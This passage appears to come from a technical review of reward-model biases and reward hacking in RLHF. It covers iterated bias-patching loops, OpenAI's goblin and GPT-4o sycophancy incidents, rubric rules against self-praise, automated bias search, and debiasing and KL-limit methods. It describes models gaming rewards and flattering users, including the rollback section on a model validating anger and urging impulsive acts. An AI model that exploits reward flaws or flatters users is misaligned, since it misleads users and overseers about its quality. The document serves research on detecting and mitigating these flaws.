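The new pairs may also have been too easy. The preferred response had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so that model probably already ranked many of the pairs correctly and had little to learn from them. A test on counterfactual pairs would have shown whether retraining removed the old biases.

Two of the new penalties, one for abrupt replies such as "Night." and one for brief sign-offs with little content, might be signs of overcorrection. Most of the original penalties are for some form of padding, so the retraining pairs could have trained the reward model to give high scores to replies that are too short.

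The experiment covers only one round of retraining. A second and third would be needed to show whether each new list of biases is shorter or less harmful than the last.

Changing the training setup didn't solve the problem either. The policy continued its own conversations for up to four replies, so the reward model's input included any habits repeated in the earlier turns. The benchmark score still fell late in training without penalties, and Dynalize found 13 flaws, some of them the same as before.

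### Did discovery slow down?

If the loop were running out of biases to find, new penalties should have become rarer. Baldo and colleagues list the step at which each one joined:

| Steps | Counseling | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

They didn't test these numbers for a trend, so the calculations here are this report's own. The Laplace test is a standard choice, and Gaudoin (1992) showed that it is well suited to detecting improvement under several classic software reliability growth models.

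The idea is simple. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate over a period $\tau$, their times $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are spread evenly over it, with mean $\tau/2$ and variance $\tau^2/12$. The test adds up the times and measures how far the sum is from what we would expect, in standard deviations. In the form given by Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis Slides 17*, the statistic is

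$$W = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n S_i - n\tau/2}{\tau\sqrt{n/12}}$$

A negative $W$ means that discoveries came early, so the rate was falling. If the rate were constant, $W$ would approximately follow a standard normal distribution and be below −1.645 only 5% of the time, so −1.645 is the usual threshold for claiming that discovery has slowed.

In counseling, the 20 steps add up to 1,892, compared with an expected 2,000, so $W = -108/258 \approx -0.42$. In stories, the 15 steps add up to 1,195, compared with an expected 1,500, so $W \approx -1.36$. Neither value of $W$ is past the threshold.

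The result depends on how we count. Five of the counseling penalties describe almost the same flaw, which is giving patients unrequested explanations of psychology or of why a technique works. They joined at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. Dynalize's duplicate check should have caught some of these, unless the earlier ones had already left the list. Counting only the first appearance gives a more negative statistic, and merging other similar penalties changes it further:

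| How we count | Penalties | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, as listed | 20 | −0.42 |
| Merging the five on unrequested explanations | 16 | −0.89 |
| Also merging three similar pairs (restating, hedging, reassuring) | 13 | −1.52 |
| Stories, as listed | 15 | −1.36 |
| Merging two on excessive length | 14 | −1.09 |

Ozment and Schechter set a precedent for merging in their OpenBSD study, where they counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one. The counseling penalties were added many steps apart, so merging them is more of a judgment call.

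The test is also weak with so few discoveries. If the true rate had fallen smoothly by half during the counseling run, the test would detect the fall only about 22% of the time with 20 discoveries. It would miss even a fall of four fifths about a third of the time. The OpenBSD data contained 87 old vulnerabilities by the end, and the slowdown became statistically significant (at a stricter threshold of −1.96) only by the end of the sixth year.

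Dynalize adds at most one new penalty per cycle, so if several flaws are visible at the start, all but one must wait, which can hide an early rush of discoveries. The limit also spaces discoveries more evenly than the Laplace test assumes, which makes the usual threshold too strict. To allow for this, we can treat each run as 40 cycles that each add one penalty or none. In stories, 11 of the first 20 cycles added a penalty, but only 4 of the last 20 did. If the rate were constant, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. In counseling, the counts were 11 and 9, and the corresponding probability is 38%.

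Discovery probably slowed in stories, but there is no clear sign that it slowed in counseling. The slowdown in stories doesn't show that the reward model was running out of biases. As the list grows, it covers more candidates, so the duplicate check rejects more of them. The policy also changes throughout the run, and each penalty changes what it learns next, so the proposer isn't sampling from a fixed set of biases. The proposer can only find flaws that the policy already shows, so continuing past 200 steps might have exposed others.

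### When exploits keep coming but get weaker

The number of new exploits may be the wrong thing to track. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) shows this for a different kind of reward, a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. An adversary looks for an answer that beats an honest one by exploiting the rubric. The rubric is then rewritten to block the exploit, and the adversary attacks again.

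In 247 of 293 cases (84%), the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch. But the exploits' average lead over honest answers fell from 0.43 at first to 0.01 by the last rewrite. A typical rewrite that the researchers kept reduced the lead by 0.37. Honest answers outscored the exploits on 33% of the repaired tasks, up from 0.1%.

The repeated repairs also improved training, raising accuracy from 0.506 to 0.533, and from 0.370 to 0.427 on difficult tasks. This is encouraging for the bound on harm, which doesn't require exploits to run out as long as they stop earning more reward than honest answers. It isn't a guarantee, because a stronger adversary might find exploits with a larger scoring advantage. Only 22% of the repaired rubrics scored the honest answer higher by the margin the researchers had set as a standard. Rubrics are also easier to repair than reward models, since anyone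 can read and rewrite a faulty criterion.

Baldo and colleagues report how common each flaw was, but not how much excess reward the reward model gave it. Measuring that excess each time a penalty was added would show whether later biases were weaker than earlier ones, which is more useful than knowing whether they were rarer.

All these loops also depend on language models to recognize bad answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared errors when they adapt to each other. It recommends anchoring the process in outside preferences or strong adversarial competition.

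### Fresh labels in every round

Iterated RLHF gets those outside preferences by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again, so nobody has to name a bias. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models: the policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. They replaced human labelers with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which let them measure quality exactly as that model defined it. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions.

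The repeated rounds clearly helped. Policies trained in the first round eventually collapsed, with gold scores turning negative once the policies had moved far enough from the starting policy (a KL divergence of about 200). With retrained reward models and a fresh start for the policy, gold scores stayed positive at the same distance. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version of the method still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

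Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest batch also gave much better results than the first round with the same amount of data, so the amount of data isn't all that matters. The labels also need to cover responses the policy currently writes. This could partly explain why Dynalize's retrained reward model did no better. Its new pairs also came from policy responses, but their labels came from the penalty list and the old reward model's scores, not from new judgments by psychologists.

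Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, though with larger reward models it did almost as well as pooling the data.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a better reward model can't always fix a policy that has already overoptimized. When they continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in round two and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarting from the original policy avoided this but meant the policy couldn't build on earlier training. Dynalize tries to intervene before the policy has overoptimized that much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, which favors small corrections during training, supports that choice.

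### Why gains level off

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect fast early gains followed by a plateau. It analyzes a loop for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs, in which annotators find the current model's errors, add them to the training data and fit a new model.

If each model fits its training data perfectly, it never repeats a known error. No two of the first three models then share a mistake, so a majority vote among them is always right. But suppose each model gets a share $\epsilon$ of its training data wrong, as real models do. These errors can include cases that earlier rounds had supposedly fixed, so the majority vote can be wrong too. If the starting data are representative, three rounds still reduce its error to around $\epsilon^2$, which for $\epsilon = 5\%$ means a small multiple of 0.25%. Shirali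 and colleagues prove that for some problems, further rounds don't improve on this, however annotators weight the old and new data. A more complicated design that runs several loops and combines their results can reach about $\epsilon^3$.

This is a worst-case result about classification, so it doesn't mean that every loop stalls after three rounds. But simulations on two popular datasets suggest that the limit can matter in practice.

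Wrong labels make things worse, which is a concern for preference data because people often disagree. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and a model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. In about 84% of its apparent failures, the model would be right and the label wrong. Training on these apparent failures would teach the model to copy the labeling errors.

The longest test with human annotators ran for 20 rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to write statements about ten paragraphs, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. Workers earned a bonus for correct examples that fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained the model on everything collected so far. For comparison, other workers wrote examples without seeing a model, or against a model that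 never changed.

For the first four rounds, ordinary examples gave the best results. Adversarial examples then gave better results, and after 20 rounds the model trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts. Workers also fooled the model less often as it improved. The Dynalize data don't clearly show such a slowdown. By round 20, accuracy had begun to level off. It reached 84.4% on the expert test, compared with 93.2% for humans, despite about 700 training examples per paragraph.

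Much of the gain didn't depend on finding failures. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on the same data, ordinary examples raised its accuracy from 69.1% to 83.1%, and adversarial ones raised it to 85.8%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but the researchers still considered them better value.

The models improved only on the ten paragraphs. On two test sets with other material, the models from all three methods did about as well as the model they started from. A reward model needs to improve on unfamiliar material too, because an optimized policy tends to write responses unlike those the loop has covered.

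## Case reports from deployed models

Companies that train models for the public fix reward-model biases repeatedly over months, and usually publish accounts of this work only after something has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI has described two failures in detail, one involving an odd word and the other flattery. In both cases, people noticed something strange before any test measured it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

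In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time, which was reasonable because an occasional "goblin" in a metaphor does little harm, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

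A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. A second analysis found that creature words clustered among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

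OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses produced during reinforcement learning for the same tasks, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with these words higher. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Comparing each response with a copy that replaced "goblin" with a plainer noun would have shown whether the word itself raised the score.

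OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. This changed the operational profile but not the model, because users could no longer choose the setting that produced most of the goblins. Mentions should have fallen by about two thirds, based on the figures above. For future training, OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the data.

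GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these repairs came too late for it. It used creature words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with a Nerdy setting. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the habit immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it was clearly relevant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the instruction publicly on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, more than five months after GPT-5.1's launch.

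An instruction of this kind works only where someone includes it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* recounts that LM Arena, the chatbot comparison site, ran GPT-5.5 without one and could plot the model's creature words. Mentions of goblins also continued in ChatGPT after attempts to remove them. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* lists examples from a single conversation about a slide presentation, including a "tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

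### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. As mentions of goblins became more common in those responses, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt. In theory, the reward should not have affected other prompts, because the formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, but training updates one set of weights for all prompts. An auditor could therefore have found no preference for goblins in any reward used on ordinary prompts and still have seen the word spread in responses to them.

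Researchers have since used goblins as a test case for this kind of spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training set made by telling a small model to be nerdy and always mention a goblin, then keeping only the responses that did.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. A model that learns from such examples starts out with the habit, and its own responses may be used to train its successor.

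To estimate roughly how long this could last, suppose half of each new model's examples come from its predecessor, the other half never mention goblins, and each model uses the word as often as its examples do. Without any reward for goblins, the rate would halve with each generation, so a habit found in 1% of responses would take seven generations to fall below 0.01%.

It may not fall at all if some other reward slightly favors the word. A bonus of $\beta \ln 2$, only 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$, doubles the odds of a response, which would be enough to cancel the halving. Such a small bonus would be easy to miss in an audit.

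Filtering the data can break this chain, but the filter has to cover the right words. OpenAI's search began with goblins and gremlins, then found more tics: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter on every animal would also discard good examples. A word filter may also miss the preference behind the words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a hypothesis that models that try too hard to write well become fixated on one or two tricks. If so, a model trained without the goblins might just adopt another trick.

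OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first measurement, largely because the early signal seemed harmless. The fix to the reward then had to wait for a later training run. Dynalize avoids that wait by adding penalties while the policy is still training, but it doesn't help with a flaw that seems too minor to penalize.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy when it rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

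OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

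Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. That is compatible with a bad result from the combination, even if the effects simply add up. Suppose that the original reward scores a sycophantic answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and that changes A and B each raise the sycophantic answer by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimization has these effects:

| Changes included | Sycophantic answer's lead | Odds of sycophancy multiplied by |
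|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 0.007 |
| A or B alone | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| Both | +0.1 | 2.7 |

When a developer tests A and B separately, sycophancy becomes rarer during training each time. It becomes more common only with the combined reward. Testing the individual changes could still give a warning if the test measured the size of the lead as well as its sign.

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, as did A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which overlap with the feedback used for the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the reward and the A/B tests will favor it, just as a reward model and its judge can share a bias.

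Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive quantitative results over their impressions and launched the update. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase to collect feedback from volunteers before a release.

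The new evaluations are the standard fix for one known bias. Being able to block a launch based on testers' impressions could matter more, because it covers problems that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

OpenAI removed the sycophantic update about five days after its rollout began, while the goblins lasted for months. One reason is that OpenAI had a recent version of GPT-4o that was good enough to restore. Restoring it also undid whatever the update had improved.

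### Rules against praise and self-praise

Some published training recipes contain rules that seem to have been added in response to problems in earlier training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who fitted the length curve.) In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the exploits into patterns and wrote a rubric to defend against them in all later stages.

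The published version of the rule checks whether a response praises the user's question in its first sentence or praises itself. "This is a great question" triggers it, as does a note calling the answer well structured and comprehensive. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject rather than the question. Any response that triggers the rule scores zero, however good the rest is.

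Huang and colleagues report that the defense made training more stable and let them train for longer, because it reduced the sudden reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs. They give no figures comparing otherwise identical runs with and without it. Looking for abnormally high rewards can also miss a flaw that nearly every response has, because its bonus no longer makes any of them stand out. The rule against praising the question checks only the first sentence, so a model could comply by moving the compliment to the second.

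The side effects the researchers describe come from training with rubrics in general. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points each, while training only on instruction following lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2 points. They call this a "seesaw effect" and reduced it by training in stages. The final model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks but lost 1.9 points on one of the instruction-following tests. They list the exact mechanisms behind reward hacking as an open question.

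The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, contains almost the same two rules. Kimi K2 judges pairs of its own responses against several rubrics, including "prescriptive" ones meant to eliminate reward hacking. These forbid opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and explaining why the response is good. The zero score in the other recipe is absolute, but Kimi K2 can weigh most of its rubrics against its own judgment.

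Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics prohibit phrases such as "I might be wrong", a rule that can easily suppress useful disclaimers along with empty ones. They also reward a single clear recommendation. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, but the length-penalty experiment is consistent with it.

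The two teams published within about a month of each other, and both listed the same two biases. Capture-recapture, a method that estimates a fish population from the overlap between two catches, would put the total number of biases at two. That estimate is not credible, because opening praise is easy to spot and the later team may have read the earlier report.

Rubrics can also fail because of what they leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The model learned to include more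 because about 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include.

Some of those items rewarded advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer. A developer might write a rule against disclaimers and end up with Moonshot's problem. *CARE* (2026) still describes rewriting flawed rubric rules or adding new ones during training as the natural remedy. That is probably right for a flaw someone has seen, but each new rule also needs a test for the opposite mistake.

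### Which failures become public

These accounts are good evidence that biases can surface after a model has passed its tests, and that developers add to their lists in response to incidents. They don't show how often either happens. A developer who catches five of a model's ten biases before release leaves five for the public to find, and so does one who catches 95 of a hundred. The public record would look the same for both, though the second developer's process for fixing biases works much better.

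Public cases are also skewed toward biases that people can easily see. Anyone can search for "goblin", and many users could notice that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. A reward for plausible but false details would be harder to notice, because each user would have to check the facts. Such a bias could go unreported even if it did more harm.

The same selection effect limits what we can learn from testers' impressions. Testers were right about GPT-4o, and a researcher's hunch led to the first goblin count. But a company has little reason to publish cases where a tester thought something felt off and was wrong, so these two successes don't show how much weight to give the next warning.

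Outsiders mostly can't see successful quiet repairs for the same reason, although some leave traces. The recent reward models that penalize long correct answers show signs of earlier work against verbosity, but those signs are visible only because that work seems to have gone too far.

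## Methods that do not need the bias named in advance

A developer can't patch a bias that nobody has noticed, so some methods automate the search for biases. Others train the reward model to resist a whole class of biases, or limit how much harm an unknown one can do. Most of these methods assume something about how biases differ from real quality, such as that biases don't depend on the prompt or that different reward models don't share them, and they fail on biases that violate the assumption.

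### Searching automatically

The search that found triple spacing works on one topic at a time. Wang and colleagues sample responses from several open models, score them with the reward model, and ask a language model which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. They don't mention bias to it, so that it won't just list biases it has read about. They test each proposed feature on counterfactual pairs, keep those that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge, ask for variations, and repeat.

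The triple-space bias shows why repeated rounds of variation help. The line of ideas that led to it began with typos, which lowered a response's score by 0.40 points. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76, and then extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91. A search that kept only features that raised the score would have dropped this line at the start. The line probably survived because the judge rated typos so poorly. With equal numbers of proposals, several rounds of variation worked better than one large batch, but Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

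The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, all from seven of the topics. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending coding answers with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and, when users asked for help with unethical behavior, describing the mistakes that get people caught. Few developers would have listed these in advance. But the search covered only one family of reward models, mainly because the judge was expensive.

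*RewardExplainer* reduces the work of repeated searches by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The training feedback comes from counterfactual tests. For one reward model, this feedback raised the share of explanations that passed these tests in both directions from 32% to 48%.

From 50 pairs of responses, the method produced six potential biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B:

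- padding,
- polished language,
- repeating the user's details,
- covering more than the user asked,
- assertive wording,
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

The researchers added these features to losing responses and trained the reward model on the new pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so finding the biases contributed only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. On another test, JudgeBiasBench, it contributed 4.4 of 5.5 points.

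More data can sometimes fix an error that nobody has named. The biggest improvement on RewardHackBench was in rejecting off-topic answers, which isn't really on the list of six. Accuracy there rose by 27 points, and ordinary data alone raised it by 22.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask a language model to write each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so checking a whole dataset takes little compute. They keep the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data, edit them out of examples, and see whether the prediction of the model being tested changes.

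That last step can change the conclusion. The researchers tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the training data, but RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, but neither model used it.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the preference data in RewardBench 2, but without testing a reward model. Apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the label in its safety comparisons. This pattern needs more investigation before it can be called a bias, since refusing a dangerous request is often correct. In a subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. Either the subset has no such patterns or short pieces of code can't express them. Topic and tone, for example, are hard to express in short code.

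All three methods still produce a list of biases for someone to patch. The list is longer and depends less on what people happen to notice, but most of the candidate features on it already appear in the sampled text or are close to it.

### Changing the training data for a whole class of biases

*RRM* (Liu et al., 2024) separates signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't. Its method, introduced earlier, adds answers to other prompts as losing responses. This makes the artifacts less useful for predicting the winner, and nobody has to identify them first.

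RRM should work against biases toward particular openings, formatting and favorite words, as long as they occur in the data. It should work less well against sycophancy and invented details about the event the user asked about. Whether an answer has either flaw depends on the prompt, so RRM would treat both as legitimate signals.

*BiasReducer* independently tests RRM on five reward models. Its own method is closer to fixing named biases, because the developer lists attributes such as length and confidence in advance. The method then selects which of these to correct on each new dataset, without labels showing which responses are better. The table shows average accuracy gains in percentage points.

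| Benchmark | RRM | Named attributes |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +4.8 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | +4.6 | +6.9 |

Naming the attributes worked better on all three benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly test well-known biases, which favors a method that starts from a list of them. They don't show which method would do better on a bias nobody had listed.

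Another option is to list good qualities instead of biases. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal methods into those that weaken the influence of spurious features, such as RRM, and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), does some of both. It first identifies the qualities that matter for a task. A language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to respond to that quality by training on the resulting pairs. It also trains on pairs that differ in ways that shouldn't matter, and learns to ignore those differences.

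A list of qualities may be easier to complete than a list of biases, because far fewer features make a response good than merely make it look good. But a list of qualities can also have gaps. If it omits "admits when the question has a false premise", the reward model may learn to ignore that as well.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin and colleagues train a policy to write poor responses that the reward model scores highly, then retrain the reward model to reject them. This policy can produce text that ordinary sampling almost never would, such as text with triple spacing. The developer still needs a way to tell that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues rely on disagreement between reward models, so they could miss a bias that the models share. Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial examples don't easily translate into descriptions of general biases,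 so a developer who retrains on them may fix something without knowing what it was.

### Restricting what the reward model can use

An information bottleneck limits how much a reward model can keep about each response. InfoRM, a method by Miao and colleagues, trains an internal representation $Z$ of the response $X$ to predict the preference label $Y$. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$I(Z;Y) - \gamma\, I(Z;X)$$

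Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for keeping information. Details that don't help predict the label add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the model should drop them.

A bottleneck removes noise, but many biases aren't noise. If people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, length helps predict the label, and it takes only one number to represent. A bottleneck could therefore keep a simple biased feature and discard a more complicated one that reflects actual quality.

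Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

$\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in this response, and $\Phi_k$ is its weight across all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of these values toward zero in the hope that the few factors that remain will represent real quality. Because no factor can subtract from the score, the model has to represent a flaw as the absence of something good.

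With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 training pairs, this raised average RewardBench accuracy from 64.5% to 72.5%. InfoRM reached 71.2%, and an ensemble of ordinary reward models reached 65.2%. Both restrictions therefore seem to improve general accuracy.

The evidence that the Bayesian method reduces bias is less convincing. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on the Easy part, where the better-looking answer is correct, rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. Total accuracy is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard parts, so the reported total of 60.4% implies about 36% on Hard, up from 33.6%. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore grew from about 43 points to 47, when it should have shrunk if the model relied less on appearance.

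A low correlation across all responses doesn't rule out a bias between two answers to the same prompt, as with the curve patch that Lamparth and colleagues tested. On Hard, the new model still scores the wrong answer higher nearly two thirds of the time.

### A guarantee that depends on who labels the data

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a method can separate quality from bias under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables describe each response, and that some represent quality while others are spurious. The goal is to recover the quality variables and train the reward model on those alone.

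Their first theorem requires a measurement of the bias, such as response length, so the bias must be identified in advance. The second doesn't, but it needs several labelers. Each labeler's judgment depends on some of the hidden variables, and the method recovers the variables that affect every labeler's judgment. If one labeler responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and confidence, the method recovers accuracy and clarity.

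For the result to be free of bias, the theory requires that

- every labeler responds to every genuine aspect of quality,
- no spurious feature influences all the labelers,
- each labeler's judgment is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, plus noise,
- the responses and the labelers' weights vary enough to distinguish the variables.

Adding labelers makes one of the first two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. Suppose each labeler independently has a 90% chance of sharing some bias. With 50 labelers, the chance that they all share it is only 0.5%, so the method will almost certainly remove it. But if each labeler also has a 5% chance of ignoring factual accuracy, the chance that all 50 respond to accuracy is only about 8%, so the method would probably discard accuracy too.

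The second condition fails when all labelers share a taste. If every labeler likes bold text at least a little, the preference data look the same as if bold text were part of quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't distinguish the two cases.

Their experiments test only the version in which the bias is known. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." to many preferred answers, so that agreement predicted correctness. They then changed how often it did so in the test data. In the worst case, their model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for a standard one and 49% for random scores. This is a real improvement, but the experiment used small, old language models and a single fixed phrase. No experiment on text yet supports the guarantee for unknown biases.

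### Averaging several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and average their scores, which helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose one of four models gives an undeserved bonus of 2 to some feature and the other three give none. The average bonus is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, optimization then multiplies the odds of the feature by about 12 instead of about 22,000. Taking the lowest of the four scores could remove the bonus.

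Neither approach helps if all four models give the same bonus. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training.

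WARM, a method by Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The models start from the same pretrained model and are trained with different settings. A developer must still train them all, but the averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Since the models share a starting point and preference data, they could easily share biases.

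### Limiting the optimizer

A developer can also limit harm without improving the reward model at all. If quality lies between 0 and 1, and the optimized policy has a KL divergence of $D$ from the reference policy, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q]\,\big| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

This bound holds for any reward model with any biases. At $D = 0.02$, it limits both losses and gains in average quality to 0.1, and once $D$ reaches 2 it no longer limits either. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies had collapsed by the time their divergence reached about 200, far outside the range where the bound is useful.

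A KL limit also restricts how common any one rare flaw can become. If the reference policy shows a flaw once in a million responses, a policy with $D = 1$ can show it in at most about 10% of responses. With $D = 10$, the maximum is about 76%.

KL limits can also fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no better than it.

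The reason is a simple trade-off. Suppose the reference policy produces errors larger than $t$ with probability $p(t)$. A policy that moves a small share $\delta$ of its responses into that region gains roughly $\delta t$ in reward and pays at most $\delta \ln(1/p(t))$ in KL divergence. The price per point of reward is therefore at most about $\ln(1/p(t))/t$. This is how the price changes for a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution:

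| Size of error $t$ | Light tail, $p = e^{-t^2/2}$ | Heavy tail, $p = 1/t^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.00003 |

When the reward error has a light tail, exploiting larger errors requires increasingly large KL divergence from the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls toward zero, because the policy can collect an enormous reward by changing only a tiny share of its responses. The formula for the optimal policy is also undefined in this case, because the constant $Z$ is infinite.

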